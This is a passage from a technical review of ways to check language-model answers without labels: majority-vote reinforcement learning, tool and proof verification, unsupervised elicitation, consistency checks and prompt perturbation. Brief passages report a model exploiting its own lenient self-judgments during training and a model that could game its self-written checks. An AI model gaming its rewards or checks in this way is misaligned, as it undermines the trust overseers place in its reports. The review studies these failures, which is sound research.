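Training gives each response with the majority answer a weight of 3 when 10% of the responses share that answer, but only 1/3 when 90% do, so it reinforces each response most strongly when the majority is least reliable. Yan and colleagues therefore reward a majority answer only if it holds at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalize answers that are both rare and uncertain.

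With 32 samples per question, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks to 49.3%, compared with 41.6% for TTRL. Most of the difference came from one benchmark where TTRL had broken down. On the other four, the average gain was 2.8 points. The rule also wouldn't help with question 2, where 50% of the samples give the tempting answer and it leads by 20 points.

Catching that error requires information from outside the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn each solution into a short program. A solution gets extra votes if running its program confirms its answer. Suppose there are 100 sampled solutions to question 2, and each confirmed solution counts as five votes. If the programs confirm 20 of the 30 right solutions and 5 of the 50 with the tempting answer, the right answer wins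 by 110 votes to 70.

In tests on five small models, this raised average accuracy on three math benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.9 points over TTRL. The largest gain on AIME 2024 was from 15.8% to 20.8%. The programs catch calculation errors, but they may miss a misreading of the question, because the model that writes them could misread it in the same way.

Formal proofs are a stricter check. In *Checking the Checkers*, three models were trained on majority answers that had to pass a proof in Lean. Their average accuracy on nine benchmarks matched what training on correct answers achieved. Methods without an outside check could delay collapse but not correct a majority that was consistently wrong.

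A model can sometimes provide the check itself if checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this by having a model judge its own solutions to puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. After about 200 steps, the model began to exploit its own lenient judgments, and the share of correct rewards fell. That share then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the puzzles. But anyone can check such a puzzle with simple arithmetic, which isn't true of a research plan.

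*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on scientific questions, starting with correct answers to 1–10% of them. Training then continues on unlabeled questions, and the model writes its own methods for checking solutions, which a separate model carries out. Part of the reward is for varied methods, because the model could otherwise reach high agreement by repeating one check that nearly every solution passes.

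### Searching for labels that predict one another

A majority vote treats each question separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for labels that fit together across many questions. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels claims as true or false. A claim might be that a solution to a math problem is correct, or that one chatbot response is better than another. ICM gives a set of labels the score

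$$U = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled claims}) - I$$

where $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$. The sum is high if the model can predict each label after reading all the others. $I$ is the number of contradictions, such as labeling two solutions to the same problem correct when they reach different answers, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the method could get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

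ICM searches step by step because there are too many combinations of labels to try them all. It begins with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with its first labels.

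Wen and colleagues then trained models on these labels and compared the results with training on other labels:

- **GSM8K (is this solution correct?):** ICM did as well as training on correct labels.
- **TruthfulQA (is this answer true?):** It again did as well as correct labels with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but somewhat worse with an 8-billion-parameter one.
- **Alpaca (which response is more helpful and harmless?):** It did better than training on labels from people.

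Without training or examples, the models were often no better than guessing on these tasks. Wen and colleagues write that their results at first seemed too good to be true, so they copied the data into a new file without labels and repeated the experiment. One of them also reproduced the findings with different code.

They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reward model, which scores the assistant's responses during training, was right on 75.0% of a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. The resulting assistant won 60% of comparisons with an assistant trained using the human-label reward model. The public version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92% against the same opponent.

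### Simpler methods and favorable conditions

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this success requires ICM's search. On Alpaca, a model shown a single example with a random label scored within one percentage point of its score with correctly labeled examples. On GSM8K, randomly labeled examples raised accuracy to about 61%, compared with 68% for correctly labeled ones. Random labels can't teach the model which solutions are right, so the examples presumably help by making the task clear.

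A second method, bootstrapping, uses the model's own predictions as examples for its next round of predictions. On GSM8K, two rounds closed much of the remaining gap. A third method removes contradictions from the model's initial predictions and trains the model on the rest. It nearly matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

The TruthfulQA result for ICM may be partly an artifact of the consistency rule used for that benchmark. The rule relied on the answer key to group answers to the same question that were either all true or all false. If the model correctly labeled one answer in a group as false, it could label the rest correctly from the rule alone.

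Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM's results with its public code. During the search on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, which is worse than guessing. Without an answer key, nobody would have known to stop the search at the peak. When the simpler methods used the full training sets, which were over ten times larger for GSM8K and Alpaca, their results mostly stayed level or fell to 50–55%, while results with correct labels improved by about 10 points.

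All of these tests took place under three favorable conditions. The training sets contained roughly as many true claims as false ones, every claim had a definite answer, and no other feature of the claims was more prominent to the model than their truth.

### The most coherent labels may not be the true ones

The third condition matters because of an older objection. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find truth in a model's hidden states without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It adds "yes" and then "no" to a question about a claim, and trains a probe to give the two versions the probabilities $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$. Training minimizes

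$$(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. A probe that detects truth satisfies both conditions.

But a probe that detects any other yes-or-no feature also gets a perfect score. Suppose the text mentions that a character called Alice agrees with some claims and disagrees with the rest. A probe would score perfectly by giving "yes" a probability of 1 when Alice agrees and 0 when she disagrees. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that, in practice, CCS can find a character's opinion instead of the truth.

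Wen and colleagues reply that ICM requires labels to predict one another as well as be consistent. This rules out arbitrary labels, but not Alice's opinions, which are easy to predict once the model notices the pattern. Labels that match what most people believe could also score well, which would produce a human simulator rather than a truthful model.

Wen and colleagues used ICM to judge which of two poems was better, where the "right" answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, as one would expect, since nothing in the task revealed this preference. The result shows that ICM finds the distinction that comes most naturally to the model. The researchers add that people would still need to check whether the model has understood a task as intended.

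Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, bootstrapping and several related methods when the favorable conditions don't hold. In the first test, the model had to identify which of two math solutions was correct, after the researchers had altered one of them, chosen at random. Adding a character who agreed with the altered solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

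The result was worse when the distracting feature was political. The researchers gave the model public statements and asked whether they were factually correct. All but one type of method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A clear description of the task may therefore not be enough to direct the method to the truth.

In another test, the model had to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they might be in real monitoring, none of the methods trained on those examples had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

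The methods also failed to detect questions without a definite answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, all of the methods were nearly as confident about the opinions as about the math, including some that ranked the math solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combines many probes, in the hope that at least some of them track the truth, and the other adds correct labels from an easier task. Both helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. They didn't test ICM or any method that retrains the whole model. Instead of ICM they used bootstrapping, which takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. ICM might still do better, although its score would also favor a prominent feature that makes the labels easy to predict.

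## How can stable errors be exposed without an answer key?

When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, asking again won't reveal the mistake. But its answers to two related questions may contradict each other, which means at least one is wrong. Spotting the contradiction doesn't require knowing the correct answer to either question.

For the reservoir question, we can ask the model what happens if the reservoir gains a fifth of its water and then loses a fifth, and separately what happens if it gains a fifth and then loses a sixth. If the model says both times that the reservoir ends with as much water as it started with, it has made a mistake, because losing a fifth leaves less water than losing a sixth. The contradiction exposes an error that more samples of the original question would have repeated, though it doesn't show which answer is wrong (it is the first, since 1.2 × 5/6 =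 1).

### Contradictions in systems nobody can grade

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this approach for AI systems that are better than any human judge. One of their test cases was Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. People can't say exactly how good White's chances are in a complicated position, but they know that some positions must give White the same chances. Rotating a board without pawns doesn't change those chances if neither side can castle, nor does playing the only legal move.

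Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). On 200,000 positions without pawns, its ratings of a position and a rotated or mirrored version differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but gave Black no chance once that move was played.

Searching eight times as many possibilities per position reduced Leela's failures by only a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that deliberately looked for failures found up to nine times as many of the larger ones as random testing did, so a low failure rate on random questions can be misleading.

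Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for forecasts. The table shows how often it broke three rules by a wide margin, with an ordinary prompt and with one that told it to answer the opposite question as well.

| Rule | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that adds the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 12.5% | 17.3% |
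| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The new prompt nearly eliminated the kind of contradiction it was designed for but didn't help with the others. The two increases may be due to chance, because the last one was five more failures on 51 sets of questions.

### A guaranteed minimum of shared error

A contradiction can also prove that two models share an error. Gorbett and colleagues' formula for joint errors requires error rates that nobody can measure without an answer key, but they also offer a partial substitute that doesn't need them. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. Each model judges the two claims separately.

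If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. Gorbett and colleagues call the share of pairs on which this happens the consistency floor:

$$\text{consistency floor} = P(\text{both accept both claims}) \;\le\; P(\text{both accept the false claim})$$

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim on ten of them. On six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The floor on shared error is 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. On the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, and if both do, their answers look exactly like two correct ones.

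No method can prove a higher minimum from these answers alone. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are both right if "larger" is true and share an error if "smaller" is true, but their answers don't show which is true.

Gorbett and colleagues measure the risk of relying on agreement by dividing the number of shared errors by the number of pairs on which the models accept the same claim. If the models in the example accept the same claim on 80 of the 100 pairs, the risk is 10/80, or 12.5%. The floor proves that the risk is at least 6/80, or 7.5%.

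They applied this to 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The floor covers four of the study's five datasets and excludes TruthfulQA, because pairing its answers would have required the answer key. The researchers judged whether a model accepted a claim in two ways, by the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked if the claim was true and by a probe trained on its hidden states.

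Many models answered "Yes" too readily, so they accepted both claims, which inflated the floor. The researchers corrected for this by adjusting each model's output to accept as many claims as its probe did. The ranges below are for the typical pair of models on three datasets, which test reading comprehension, judging whether one text implies another, and identifying the sentiment of film reviews.

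| How researchers read the verdicts | Jointly accepted claims that are false | Minimum the floor proves |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 8–37% | 2–11% |
| Probes on hidden states | 5–22% | 0.5–5% |

Up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were false. On the fourth dataset, which has simple facts like the example about 61 and 72, the rate was below 3%. These rates are higher than in most ordinary use because every pair of claims contains a false one. Models that guessed would be wrong on at least half of the claims they both accepted.

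Across all five datasets, two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims in their outputs, while probes of their hidden states both accepted 9.1%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, which reduced the overlap expected by chance from 9.3% to 5.4%. The extra overlap from correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%, and the probes' errors were no less correlated than the outputs' (0.28 versus 0.25). The comparison favors the probes, because the researchers trained them on labeled claims. Reading a model's hidden states may therefore make a checker more accurate without making it more independent.

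### What contradiction checks can't see

A model with a coherent misconception doesn't contradict itself. If it treats a gain of a fifth and a loss of a fifth as cancelling out, it will label "the reservoir ends no lower than it started" true and "the reservoir ends lower" false. Both answers are wrong, but they are consistent with each other. Contradiction checks are therefore better at catching careless or confused answers than stable errors, which resampling also misses.

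Training for consistency makes this worse. Gorbett and colleagues trained some probes on one claim from each pair and others on both. They used logistic probes, which are ordinary fitted classifiers, and mass-mean probes, which compare the average hidden states for true and false claims. The table shows the proportion of shared errors that the floor could prove.

| Dataset | Logistic, one claim | Logistic, both claims | Mass-mean, one claim | Mass-mean, both claims |
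|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 98% | 48% | 81% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 62% | 37% | 20% | 5% |
| Whether one text implies another | 60% | 39% | 46% | 21% |
| Film reviews | 59% | 37% | 32% | 34% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, training on both claims lowered the share. A probe that has learned to treat the two claims as opposites rarely accepts both, so more of its remaining errors are consistent, though it doesn't necessarily make more errors. The floor is zero for any model that never contradicts itself, whatever its error rate, so a low floor after such training is no reason to trust the model's answers.

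Forecasts show a similar problem. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scored models on ten logical rules by calculating how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against their contradictions. More consistent models were generally more accurate. The correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another for a rule about conditional probabilities, but 0.60 and −0.36 for the rule about opposites. Part of the relationship presumably exists because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

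When Paleka and colleagues then adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster could pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question. Consistency is therefore a poor target for training, though it is a useful clue about models that haven't been trained to be consistent.

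Estimating error rates from agreement doesn't make up for the lack of an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate an upper limit on shared error. On the film reviews, shared errors lowered the estimated limit below the actual rate for about two thirds of the model pairs.

The floor is also guaranteed only when exactly one claim in each pair is true. Writing the opposite of an arithmetic claim is easy, but a research plan has no obvious opposite.

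### Searching for the errors that remain

The floor shows how many errors two models must share, but not where the rest are. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector to find false claims among those that both models' probes had accepted. With mass-mean probes, its AUROC was 0.82 on new claims from the same dataset but only about 0.65 on datasets it wasn't trained on, and sometimes worse than chance.

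Reading both models' hidden states worked no better than reading only one model's, so the detector was not picking up a signal specific to shared errors. A logistic probe trained to recognize true claims did better, with an AUROC of 0.90 on familiar datasets. Like Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe, these methods need questions with known answers, and the results suggest that those questions should closely resemble the ones being checked.

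A simpler score, which requires no labels beyond those used to train the probes, ranks agreed claims by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting them. With logistic probes, its AUROC was 0.77, better than the detector's 0.73 on the same claims. Of the 10% of agreed claims that this score ranked as most doubtful, 23% were false, compared with 10% of agreed claims overall. This is a sensible way to decide what people should check first, though it would miss errors where both probes are confident.

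### Changing something that shouldn't matter

Another approach is to change a detail of the question and see if the answer stays the same. *SAC3* (2023) found that ChatGPT consistently answered "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" incorrectly, so resampling failed to expose the error. Changing the prompt can expose such an error if the prompt helped to cause it, so the errors a test can detect depend on what it changes.

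| Change | Source of error it can reach | Errors likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options | A habit of choosing a certain letter or position | A false belief about the content of an option |
| Reword the question | A misleading phrase or a familiar wording | A misconception that any wording brings up |
| Remove a suspected cue | A shortcut or a memorized solution | Errors with a different cause |
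| Add outside evidence | Missing or outdated knowledge | Errors that the evidence shares or doesn't address |

Ding's shuffling experiment showed that the order of options can produce much of a model's agreement with itself. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested whether reordering also helps to identify wrong answers. They shifted each question's options by one place and ran Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a second time. The difference between the two runs had an AUROC of 0.732, a modest improvement on the 0.682 for the uncertainty in the model's original answer. For choosing which doubtful questions to pass to a larger model, the original uncertainty worked better for the same total computation, because it didn't need the second run.

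Rewording can be used on more kinds of questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on several wordings of each question, with random sampling turned off. GPT-4.1's answers did not all receive the same grade (right, wrong or not attempted) on 30% of questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and on 15% of grade-school math problems. But voting across the wordings hardly changed its accuracy, which went from 38.3% to 38.4% on SimpleQA and from 94.0% to 93.6% on the math problems. Rewording can therefore show that an answer is doubtful without showing which answer is right.

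Having the model reword the question itself can hide its uncertainty. When Qwen3-8B wrote several versions of a SimpleQA question before answering, it declined to answer less often, so its share of wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%, while its share of right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%.

A change in an answer is weaker evidence of error when it takes a deliberate search for difficult wordings to produce it than when an ordinary rewording does, because such a search may also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write rewordings that do this to other models' answers while keeping the question's meaning.

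Rewording a question may also change its meaning slightly, so a different answer could be correct. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) avoided this problem by asking about charts. A program drew the same data in eight styles, so the correct answer stayed the same. For all three small vision models tested, agreement across the eight drawings was a better sign of correctness than agreement across eight answers sampled from a single drawing, and voting across drawings was also more accurate. The choice of plotting software had the largest effect on the answers.

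They also worked out when agreement can prove that the most common answer is right. Let $p$ be the share of right answers and $\beta$ the share of the most common wrong answer, and suppose that for some number $L$

$$\beta \le \frac{1-p}{L}$$

If the most common wrong answer makes up at most $1/L$ of all wrong answers, its share of all answers is also at most $1/L$. Any answer with a larger share must therefore be right. With $L = 2$, for instance, agreement above 50% proves that the answer is right.

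On charts where the majority was wrong, the median $L$ was only 1.33 to 1.50, corresponding to thresholds of 67% to 75%. Half of those charts had a lower $L$, so some wrong majorities could still pass. Measuring $L$ also requires an answer key, and training can lower $L$. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own majority answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs.

Removing a cue is most useful when someone already suspects what caused the answer. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models programming problems from a popular practice site and repeatedly deleted words from the descriptions. When the prompt included a descriptive function name, the models still wrote code that passed the original tests about 85% of the time. With a neutral name, the rate fell to about 65%. In many cases, the descriptive name was apparently enough for the models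 to recall a memorized solution.

They also reversed tasks by changing a single word, such as "max" to "min". In 46% of cases, the code still passed the original tests, so the models had given the old solution to a new problem. Some of these answers may be reasonable, because the function name still described the old task. But the method is useful for finding stable errors. If a change to the question should change the answer and doesn't, the model is probably responding to something else. Changing the reservoir's loss from a fifth to a sixth tests for this.

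Outside evidence can correct a belief that the other changes don't affect, but it can also mislead. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added misleading context to 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, and accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. An answer that changes in response to new text may therefore have been correct originally, so the test's reliability depends on the quality of the added evidence.

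Xu and colleagues found that a right answer was more robust if the model also knew related facts. When other AI agents gave a wrong answer first, accuracy fell by 17.6 points where the model knew the related facts best and by 28.8 points where it knew them least. Asking related questions could therefore help to distinguish real knowledge from an isolated memory. However, this check requires correct answers to the related questions, and the experiment included only answers that were initially right, so it doesn't show how well the check would identify errors.

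### A direct test across size and thinking time

None of these methods shows whether an answer that stays the same in larger models and after longer reasoning is more likely to be right. No published study appears to have measured this while varying both model size and reasoning length. Faghih and colleagues come closest. They tested six sizes of Qwen3, each with and without long reasoning. Larger size and long reasoning were both associated with higher accuracy and more consistent answers across different wordings. But these results are averages, so they don't show whether the consistent answers were the accurate ones.

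*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) also compares several model sizes with and without reasoning, over ten runs each. Variation between runs fell from about 9 percentage points for 1-billion-parameter models to 4 for those with 8 billion or more. One of the smallest models was fairly stable but among the least faithful to the information it was given. Althoubi's data cover two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, so they might allow a small version of the missing test.

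A full version would use questions with known answers, several sizes from one family and several reasoning budgets. With four sizes, three budgets and ten samples of each combination, every question would get 120 answers. Researchers should record all of them. They should also record the number of tokens used, because effort settings aren't comparable between models. In *EpiQAL* (2026), switching from low to high effort made GPT-5-mini's reasoning about ten times longer but hardly changed the length of reasoning in DeepSeek's models.

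The answer to judge would be the one that the largest model gives most often with the longest reasoning. Each question then fits one of four patterns, and each pattern has an innocent explanation and a worrying one:

| Smaller models agree | Shorter reasoning agrees | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The question is easy | Models of every size share a misconception |
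| Yes | No | The question takes several steps | Longer reasoning leads every size astray |
| No | Yes | Only the large model knows the answer | The misconception grows with size |
| No | No | The question needs both size and time | Long reasoning misleads the large model |

The main result would be the accuracy for each pattern. But comparing raw accuracy could make stability look informative when it only reflects difficulty. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026), a stability score clearly separated right from wrong answers on MATH, but the two groups partly overlapped on harder competitions such as AIME. These invented numbers show how large the effect can be:

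| Questions | Stable answers | Right | Changing answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy | 800 | 90% | 200 | 90% |
| 1,000 hard | 200 | 30% | 800 | 30% |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 78% | 1,000 | 42% |

Stable answers are right far more often than unstable ones overall, but once we know how hard a question is, stability doesn't help predict whether the answer is right. It would therefore be no use to someone who faces only hard questions. Difficulty has to be measured independently of the tested models, for example by the share of people who solved each problem. If it were measured by the models' own accuracy, questions with stable right answers would count as easy by definition.

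Stability should also have to improve on the largest model's own confidence as a predictor of correctness, since confidence takes less computation to measure. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They measured how well a model's belief in a claim held up when combined with other claims the model didn't reject, then compared claims in which the model had equal confidence. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs shifted more when someone challenged them in conversation. They measured resistance to challenge, though, and the joint test would have to measure correctness.

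One way to include both controls is a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d + \beta_2 c + \beta_3 s + \beta_4 t + \beta_5 st$$

Here $d$ is the question's difficulty and $c$ is the largest model's confidence. The value of $s$ is 1 if the smaller models give the same answer and 0 otherwise, and $t$ is 1 if shorter reasoning gives the same answer and 0 otherwise. If $\beta_3$, $\beta_4$ and $\beta_5$ are all about zero, stability adds no information beyond difficulty and confidence. If $\beta_3$ is 0.7, agreement across sizes doubles the odds that an answer is right when the answer changes with reasoning length. $\beta_5$ shows whether passing both tests is stronger or weaker evidence than the two separate effects combined. For a fair comparison, the confidence estimate should use as much computation as the stability tests, for example by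 drawing more samples from the largest model.

The test should include questions that invite known misconceptions, each matched with a similar question that has no tempting wrong answer. Researchers would report results for the two groups separately, since a small number of misconception questions would hardly affect the overall average. This would also test the assumption that the larger model or the longer chain of reasoning should be believed when answers differ.

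Finally, anyone using the results needs a small labeled sample of their own questions to decide which patterns to accept. If 60 randomly chosen answers with a given pattern are all correct, the error rate for that pattern is probably below 5%, because a higher rate would produce 60 correct answers less than 5% of the time. The sample must resemble the questions that nobody can check, especially in difficulty, because answers that agree can be reliable on one set of questions but mostly wrong on a harder one, as they were on the medical benchmarks.
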